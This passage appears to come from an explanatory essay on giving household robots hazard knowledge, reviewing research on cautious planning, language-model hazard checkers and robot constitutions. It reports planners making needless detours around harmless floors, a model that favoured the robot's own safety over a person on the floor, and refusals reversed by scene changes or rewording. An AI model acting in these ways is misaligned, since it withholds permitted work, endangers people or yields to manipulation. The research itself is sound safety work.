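| −10 | −3 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 2 |

A robot that goes by the average takes the short route, as it would if it followed the written reward literally, while one that goes by the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the worst case. In their trials, taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole route. The robot represents its uncertainty by a sample of possible rewards, and a single reward in the sample seldom contains the worst value for every kind of ground. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper that builds on the method, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little.

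Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the easier tests, each kind of ground, including lava, gave a separate signal, and the cautious robot avoided lava substantially more often than a robot that took the written reward literally. In one variant, lava resembled the target to one sensor and grass to the other, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

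The harder tests are closer to a real bathroom because the robot had no signal for lava. It received 50 numbers for each square, and lava produced different numbers from dirt, grass and the target. When the engineer's reward was a direct function of those numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, the cautious robot and the literal one both did much worse. The classifier had to put lava into one of its three categories, and there was a fair chance it would label at least one lava square as the target. A vacuum cleaner that sorts floors into tile, wood and carpet would have the same problem, because it would have to label the flood as one of them, most likely tile.

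The method therefore needs no entry for the hazard, but it does need measurements in which the hazard looks different, and a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one. It also takes a lot of computation, because the program must solve a planning problem for each candidate, and the experiments used small maps and simple rewards. The worst-case rule also makes the robot leave work undone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their robot avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. For a vacuum cleaner, the usual surprise would be a new rug, which the robot would avoid for as long as it lay there unless somebody corrected the robot.

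### Asking about the rug

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key, and in a home the obvious person to ask is the owner. One answer about the rug would recover most of a year's lost cleaning. At 37 questions a year, the robot would interrupt its owner about every ten days, which most people could probably tolerate. They might not tolerate it in a house with small children, where the floor changes every hour and the robot would have to ask more often.

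The robot can ask fewer questions by asking only when the answer would change what it does. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that alters nothing it is unsure about. If it finds one, it goes ahead, and otherwise it asks which things it may alter. In a later version, it stops work if it cannot avoid the side effects. A vacuum cleaner built this way would drive round an unfamiliar sock without asking, and would ask only if the sock blocked the doorway.

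People are imperfect sources too, because their answers can be late or biased. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the robot's description of a situation may not match the person's. For example, an owner might not know what "Unknown surface in sector 14" means. The owner of the flooded bathroom is also out, so the robot would have to wait at the door, which is the right thing to do in this case.

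For damage that is annoying but not serious, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that the agent learn a penalty from feedback and then plan again, giving up no more than a fixed share of its task performance, called the *slack*, to avoid side effects. A robot that earns 50 points a day from cleaning five rooms, with a slack of 10 per cent, could give up half a room's worth of cleaning to protect the paintwork. In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If the way round takes ten times as long, the owner may prefer a dirty rug. The method usefully lets somebody set the limit in advance. But it puts the task ahead of the side effects, so Saisubramanian and colleagues do not recommend it where safety is at stake, and feedback would be a poor way to learn about floods.

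Another suggestion is to change the room instead of the robot. An owner can pick up cables, roll up a rug or shut the bathroom door. This requires no learning, and earlier studies with volunteers found that users were generally willing to make small changes. Shutting the bathroom door protects the robot from floods, shampoo and floorboards, but it also means the robot never cleans that room.

So the extra premise holds up fairly well for a household robot. The broad rules reduce how much it cleans, and the easiest way to recover that cleaning is to ask a person who can recognize a rug.

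### Whether to write knowledge by hand at all

If hand-written lists are always incomplete, designers might do better to drop them and rely on learning. Richard Sutton makes the general case for this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that this helps for a while before search and learning, general methods that make use of growing computing power, overtake it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

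The essay is persuasive about the tasks it covers, and part of the flooded room problem resembles them. Recognising water in an image is a computer vision task, and in that field trained networks have mostly replaced hand-written tests for brightness and colour. These networks still do badly in unfamiliar places, as the Brisbane recordings showed.

Makers of industrial robots and developers of self-driving cars have never stopped hard-coding parts of the models their machines use. Waymo's interim remedy after the San Antonio flood was also hard-coded, so the company did not have to wait for its cars to learn from more floods.

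Combining learned and hand-written knowledge in one machine is close to routine work for engineers. In a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each, every table can come from a different source. The table that links the camera image to "flooded" could come from training, while an engineer types in the 90 per cent chance that entering a flooded room breaks the robot.

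An engineer's figure may not work as intended in a machine that forms its own concepts. The engineer attaches the figure to the variable "flooded". If a robot learns to sort floors into hundreds of unlabelled types, it may class a flooded floor as one of those and plan with that type instead, so the figure has no effect. It might equally attach the figure to polished tiles. These errors are very unlikely in a vacuum cleaner with a few dozen fixed variables, but they could occur in a general household robot that has to cope with new objects.

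Sutton's evidence also comes from tasks in which a mistake does very little harm. A program can lose a million games of Go and start another, and a speech recogniser that gets one word wrong can still process the next. None of his examples involves a learner that can make the crucial mistake only once, so they do not show that such a learner can manage without being told about the danger.

Learning in a simulator or across a fleet, which a defender of the essay could propose, still requires somebody to simulate the water or pay for the broken robots. The best-known Go programs that taught themselves by playing had the rules of the game from the start, which amounts to a complete action model. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules, but it too could lose as many games as it needed to while learning.

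Sutton was writing about which research succeeds over decades. A company can agree with him and still write a rule about water into its robots' software. If a learned system later keeps the robots out of a few hundred deliberately flooded test rooms without that rule, the company can consider deleting it.

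## Hazard knowledge taken from language models

A company can also give its robots knowledge about water without writing a rule or breaking any machines, by using a *language model*, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its training text includes product manuals, repair guides and complaints about wet phones, and a network that predicts such text well has to associate water with short circuits. A robot that uses the network has this association as prior knowledge.

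The same model could also cover hazards that the designers forgot to list, since it probably associates long hair with rotating brushes and draughts with slamming doors. But an association helps the robot only if the model produces it when the robot is at the bathroom door and the rest of the software acts on it.

### From the image to the route

*Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) describes a planner, CoRS, that gets its judgements of danger from a language model. CoRS is meant for service robots in places such as supermarkets and hospitals, but the method also suits the flat where the robot can reach the bedroom through either the flooded bathroom or the dry study.

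1. Cameras take pictures of each region of the floor.
2. A vision-language model describes each region in neutral words.
3. A language model reads the description and the robot's instruction, writes a reason, and answers whether the region is worth a detour. It also compares regions in pairs to decide which one the robot should avoid more.
4. The program sorts the regions and the length of the route into a single ranking, and an ordinary search finds the best route on the map.

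If avoiding a region ranks above keeping the route short, the robot goes round it when there is a way round. If avoiding it ranks lower, the robot drives through whenever that is shorter. The table shows what should happen at the flooded bathroom and what could go wrong, with the robot's movement added as the last step.

| Step | Correct result | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The picture shows the wet floor | The water is out of view or looks like polished tile |
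| Description | "A bathroom with standing water" | The text mentions the bath and the mat but not the water |
| Judgement | Worth a detour, because water would short the robot | The model treats the robot as waterproof |
| Plan | Through the study | The route uses a door that does not exist |
| Movement | The robot follows the route | The robot drives into the bathroom anyway |

If each step in a five-step chain works 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and the errors are independent, the whole chain works about 77 per cent of the time.

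The description was the weakest step in Endo and colleagues' tests. CoRS behaved correctly in 79 per cent of problems when a vision-language model described the pictures, and in 95.3 per cent when the researchers instead supplied the texts from which they had made the pictures. In a rival method, the language model wrote the route itself, and 67 per cent of its routes were invalid. CoRS avoids this problem by leaving the route to the search.

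The judgement step depends on whether this particular robot is waterproof, a fact that general text cannot supply. The designers would have to add it to the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, so even this robot would need a little hand-coded knowledge.

A ranking is also weaker than a ban. If the only way to the bedroom led through the flooded bathroom, CoRS would send the robot through the water, because it always returns a route if one exists. That may be right for a hospital robot in a damp corridor, but a vacuum cleaner would also need a shield or a simple rule.

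### Naming a hazard and acting on it

A language model may correctly answer that water damages electronics and still plan a route through water when its task is to clean the bedroom. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do during a task. It has 161 household scenarios with 388 hazards in a physics simulator, and the agent can discover some hazards only after it has started work. For example, an agent that has to put an apple on a plate finds that the plate is dirty only when it opens the cabinet, and it should wipe the plate before putting the apple on it. The benchmark checks each safety condition at the step where it matters, because a check of the final scene would also pass an agent that wiped the plate too late.

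The table gives results for three of the models. In the first two columns of figures, the prompt contained only a general reminder to consider hazards. In the last column, the prompt listed the exact safety conditions.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Completed it safely with the conditions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 58.8% |
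| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 66.3% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to notice hazards, since the better models can mostly follow safety conditions once they have them. When asked to describe the hazards before planning, GPT-4o named 53.3 per cent of them.

GPT-4o met 81.5 per cent of the safety conditions that applied after a risky step, such as turning off the stove after cooking, but only 16.7 per cent of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the later conditions from its record of past actions, whereas the earlier ones depend more on examining the scene. A robot vacuum has to notice the water in a flooded bathroom before it goes in, which is the kind of condition GPT-4o usually missed.

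Telling the models to list the risks before planning helped on average, but they then completed fewer tasks. For GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed fell from 81.3 to 53.8 per cent, while the share completed safely stayed at 33.8 per cent. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The simulator includes only changes that the agent causes, so it has no hazards that arise on their own, such as a burst pipe.

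*SafeMind* (2025) reports a similar gap using still pictures. In one group of tasks, the instruction is harmless but the scene makes it dangerous, as when somebody asks the agent to turn on a microwave with a cat inside. GPT-4o by itself acted safely in 19.1 per cent of these tasks. When the instruction stated the safety constraint, GPT-4o followed it in 89.7 per cent of cases. The lower figure is more relevant to the vacuum cleaner, because "clean the bathroom" is a harmless instruction that becomes dangerous when the bathroom is flooded.

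The remedy in the paper is to give the model written constraints and check its plans against them. The paper distinguishes three types of constraint:

- A *factual* constraint must hold at every step, such as "never be in a flooded room".
- A *causal* constraint puts one action before another, such as "check the floor before entering".
- A *temporal* constraint sets a time limit, such as "leave within two steps of detecting water".

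The SafeMindAgent system stores its safety knowledge as plain-language sentences, each with a reason. One is that the agent should keep electronic devices away from water because water can cause short circuits. The program retrieves the sentences that fit the task and the scene and gives them to the planner. It then checks both the plan and the final list of actions, and if either violates a safety rule, the program sends it back for correction.

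With GPT-4o as its model, SafeMindAgent acted safely in 72.8 per cent of the tasks with dangerous scenes, compared with 42.2 per cent for the safest of five other agent designs. It both avoided the hazard and completed the instruction in 59.8 per cent of these tasks. These figures may somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers drew 300 constraints from 300 of the benchmark's own tasks and tested the agent on the rest. GPT-4o's training text surely covered the dangers of water, yet the model apparently still benefits from written reminders of this kind, which anyone who hopes that learning will replace hand-coding has to explain.

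More knowledge can get lost if the learned model also controls the motors. Developers build *vision-language-action models* by training a vision-language model further on robot data until it outputs movements. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models, which answered questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures. Most did well on colours but scored close to chance on subjects such as emotions, traffic signs and living things. The original vision-language models, which answered in words, scored roughly 20 to 40 points higher in most subjects.

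Kachaev and colleagues could often recover the right answer from a network's middle layers even when the robot arm it controlled chose the wrong picture, so some of the information remained. None of their question categories covered household hazards, so the loss may be larger or smaller for knowledge about floods. A robot vacuum cleaner can avoid the problem if a conventional control program drives its wheels.

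### A separate hazard checker

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) moves the judgement of danger from the planner to a second model. This checker receives an image and a proposed action, judges whether the action is risky, names one of seven types of risk, and describes the hazard. It occupies the same position as a shield, but because it is a trained network, nobody can prove that it will stop every dangerous action.

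One example from Choi and colleagues is a plant on a windowsill with a power strip directly below. Watering the plant is an electrical risk, but moving the power strip away is safe. To teach the checker this difference, they varied hazards and actions separately. Some training examples show the same scene with a harmless action, and others show the same action without the power strip. The training set has about 15,100 image-action pairs, all with generated images, and the test set has 329 pairs with real photographs.

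The checker reports the hazard and the type of risk separately because the planner needs both to respond well. Choi and colleagues gave planners different versions of this information at risky moments and compared the planners' next actions with the precautions people had chosen.

| Information given to the planner | Chose the right precaution |
|---|---|
| Hazard and risk type both correct | 90.4% |
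| Risk type wrong | 78.5% |
| Hazard wrong | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

In one case, a kettle stood on a wet sink, and the planner received the label "slipping" although the real risk was electrical. It took a general precaution that did not reduce the electrical risk. At the flooded bathroom, the same wrong label might lead the robot to slow down but still drive in, much as the Waymo car did in San Antonio.

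The checker is not yet good enough to protect a robot. In the photographic tests, the larger of its two versions correctly judged whether an action was risky 54.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the highest-scoring model, with 58.4 per cent. The set is roughly balanced between risky and harmless cases, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. People scored 85.6 per cent on a sample of the same tests.

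False alarms account for much of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3 per cent of the harmless cases as risky. At that rate, if floods occurred on 1 room visit in 1,000, only about 0.12 per cent of alarms would be for real floods, even if the model detected every flood. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary rooms, because many of the harmless test cases contain a real hazard that the proposed action happens to avoid. Choi and colleagues' checker raised fewer false alarms, but they have not tested it on a physical robot, and it cannot detect a hazard outside the picture.

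### Detours round harmless floors

Endo and colleagues measured how this caution affects a robot's routes. They built a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital and set 1,350 route problems in them, with instructions ranging from a bare task to detailed rules about what to avoid. For each problem, they decided in advance which regions the robot should avoid and which it should cross. They counted a detour as needless if their own route went straight through the area the robot avoided. Some regions, such as the floor beneath a worker on a ladder, were off limits under every instruction.

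| Planner | Needless detours | Crossed a region that was off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path | 0% | 65–85% |
| Treats every region as worth avoiding | 66.7% | 25% |
| Language model picks one of three routes | 0–10% | 31.5–43% |
| Language model scores each region by itself | 38–72% | 0.5–24% |
| CoRS | 30–48.7% | 0–6.5% |

The ranges cover the three environments. CoRS rarely crossed an off-limits region, but it made a needless detour in more than a third of the problems where the robot should have gone straight on. Comparing regions helped because regions scored separately tended to get high and similar scores. If a wet floor and a person on a ladder get nearly the same score, the robot cannot use the scores to decide which to avoid first.

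A stronger model did not reliably reduce the needless detours. CoRS normally used Claude Haiku 4.5 for its judgements and took needless detours in 38.2 per cent of the relevant problems. The figure was 17.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5 and 42.5 per cent with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's judgements about which of two regions was worse matched the researchers' best, but it made the robot go around 91 per cent of all regions.

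One picture showed a cleaning sign on a dry floor. The description mentioned the sign but not the dry tiles, so Opus 5 reasoned that there might be a film of water too thin to see and chose a detour twice as long as the direct route. The inference was fairly sensible given only that description, since people put out such signs when floors are wet. The mistake came from the description step, and using a more careful judge led to a longer route. For a vacuum cleaner that water can destroy, even a small chance of an unseen puddle might justify the detour, though a thin film probably would not.

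In another problem, Endo and colleagues let the judging model reason more before each answer. The robot then avoided a puddle rather than a person crouching beside a fallen cane. The researchers observe that the extra reasoning had shifted the model's focus from the people on the floor to the robot's own safety. Designers who tell a language model that water will ruin the robot should therefore also tell it that people matter more than the robot.

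### Constitutions for robots

A robot's *constitution* is a set of written rules that developers put in the prompt of the language model that plans the robot's actions. The rules are only input to the model, so they cannot block an action the way a shield can.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used models to write constitutions, or sets of rules, for robots. The models generated rules from images and hospital injury reports, then amended them to allow for exceptions. To test the results, the team released the ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's judgements about what a robot should do with people's. With the best generated constitution, agreement reached 84.3 per cent, higher than with the human-written constitutions or with none.

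Later in 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by Jindal and colleagues introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. This version adds generated videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous, a format that would suit water spreading across a floor. It also tests whether models' answers stay within the physical limits of a particular robot. Both versions mainly test answers about a situation, so a high score does not show that a robot would act on those answers while cleaning.

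Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, gave a constitution to Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a Google model for planning robot tasks. The model refused 846 (about three quarters) of the 1,121 tasks that a dataset's creators had labelled unsafe. Ordinary changes to the scene reversed some of these refusals, mostly where the scene made a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous, such as a request to clean the bathroom during a flood.

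There is less evidence on the effect of rewording a request. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a paper on when a robot should ask before acting, cites earlier work in which rewording a request without changing its meaning changed the rate at which software agents acted by tens of percentage points. The effect might be smaller for a robot with a constitution, but a careful manufacturer would test several wordings of every dangerous request. A hand-coded ban on wet rooms does not have this weakness, since it depends only on the state of the room.

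### Rules that a model writes for itself

A language model can also derive its rules from warnings. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes a method for this called EPO-Safe. The model plans a series of moves, and after they have been simulated, it learns which steps were dangerous but not why. After every three attempts, it compares them, guesses what caused the warnings, and rewrites a short list of rules for its next attempts. The network does not change, so everything it has learned is in the list.

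Gallego tested EPO-Safe on five of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds and on text versions of the same problems. In one gridworld, the direct route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. After one round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that pushing the box from the north was dangerous and pushing it from the west was safe. Its median score on the hidden safety measure was 43, compared with 35 for an agent that received only the visible reward. Reward-only agents sometimes became less safe as they revised their rules. In a boat race, one started with the best policy and ended with the worst after two revisions.

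False warnings had a limited effect on safety on average. When half of the safe steps also triggered a warning, the safety score fell by 15 per cent across the five gridworlds, but by 59 per cent in one of them.

The flooded bathroom is harder because the rules cover only dangers that the agent has already met, and a soaked vacuum cleaner seldom runs again. Somebody or something must also recognise the danger to send the warning. EPO-Safe would therefore be more useful in a simulator that includes water, or for a manufacturer with records from broken robots. Engineers could then read the resulting rule and correct it before installing it in other machines.

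People would need to read a language model's description of hazards carefully. In one gridworld, a button disables the mechanism that can interrupt the agent. The model wrote that the button's square was a "dangerous hazard", which kept the agent off the button but didn't identify why the button was dangerous. A robot vacuum cleaner might similarly learn never to enter the bathroom, and then leave a dry bathroom dirty and drive into a flooded kitchen.

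### Acting, asking or refusing

Derner's CATWAY gives a robot a third choice besides carrying out an instruction and refusing it, which is to ask. It estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The operator sets the costs. Derner uses these:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
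| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the owner tells the vacuum cleaner to clean the bathroom, and there is a probability *q* that a flood makes this unsafe. Carrying out the instruction has an expected loss of 20*q*, asking has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 1 + *q*, and refusing has an expected loss of 4(1 − *q*). The robot should therefore go in if *q* is below 1/19 (about 5.3 per cent), refuse if *q* is above 60 per cent, and ask in between.

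After an alarm from the flood detector described earlier, *q* is about 1.9 per cent, so with these costs the robot would drive in. If the operator raises the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100, the lower threshold falls to 1/99, or about 1 per cent, and the robot asks first. The owner might answer from work that the floor is only shiny. CATWAY then adds the answer to its information and makes a final choice to carry out or refuse the instruction.

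The probabilities are harder to get than the thresholds. CATWAY asks the language model to classify the instruction ten times and to rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A statistical formula that Derner fitted to household instructions turns these answers into probabilities. The ten votes alone are often too crude, because the formula then gives the same probability to every instruction that gets all ten votes for "clear". If that probability is below the threshold for acting, the robot will never act. This happened with two of the six model configurations that Derner tested.

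CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, though a true failure rate of about 2 per cent could produce the same result. Its average cost on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler ways of using the same models. Derner also tested CATWAY in two new robot settings and on another team's benchmark, without refitting the formula. Its cost was significantly lower in about half of those comparisons and never significantly higher. However, each decision requires eleven model outputs, compared with one for a direct prompt. The tests also used written descriptions of scenes, and a description that left out the water would mislead CATWAY just as it would mislead CoRS.

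### Compared with hand-coding

For the vacuum cleaner, the two sources of hazard knowledge have different weaknesses.

| | Hand-coded knowledge | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Hazards that somebody listed | Many hazards that people write about, but few facts about this robot or home |
| Predictability | The same sensor readings give the same decision | The decision can change with the wording, the description or the model |
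| Checking | Engineers can read it and sometimes prove that it works | Engineers can read its reasons and rules, but have to test whether it follows them |
| Typical error | Misses a hazard that nobody listed | Overlooks a hazard it can name, or avoids a harmless floor |

The strongest argument for using a language model is that it can cover hazards the designers did not list. A hand-coded program with no entry for hair would not have helped the woman in Changwon, but a language model given a picture of her asleep on the floor might well have kept the robot away. The argument is much weaker for water, which the designers already list as a hazard.

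A written reason helps engineers find mistakes, as it did with the cleaning sign, but it does not guarantee what the model's next decision will be. An update to the model can also change behaviour that engineers have already tested. When a hand-coded rule changes, they can at least see which line is different.

A missed flood does the same harm whichever source of hazard knowledge failed, and far more harm than a needless detour. Consulting a language model also takes time. The larger version of Choi and colleagues' checker took about 0.7 seconds per decision on a powerful graphics card, and a robot moving at 30 centimetres a second travels about 20 centimetres in that time. This delay is acceptable if the check begins while the robot is still in the hall, but too long if it begins at the edge of the water.

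Designers can avoid the delay by querying the language model before they sell the robot. To build their benchmark, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract safety principles from household scenes. People then removed the principles that were too rare or too hard to simulate, which left 30. A vacuum maker could ask the model for everything that might be on a bathroom floor, then have engineers discard the implausible answers and hand-code the rest.
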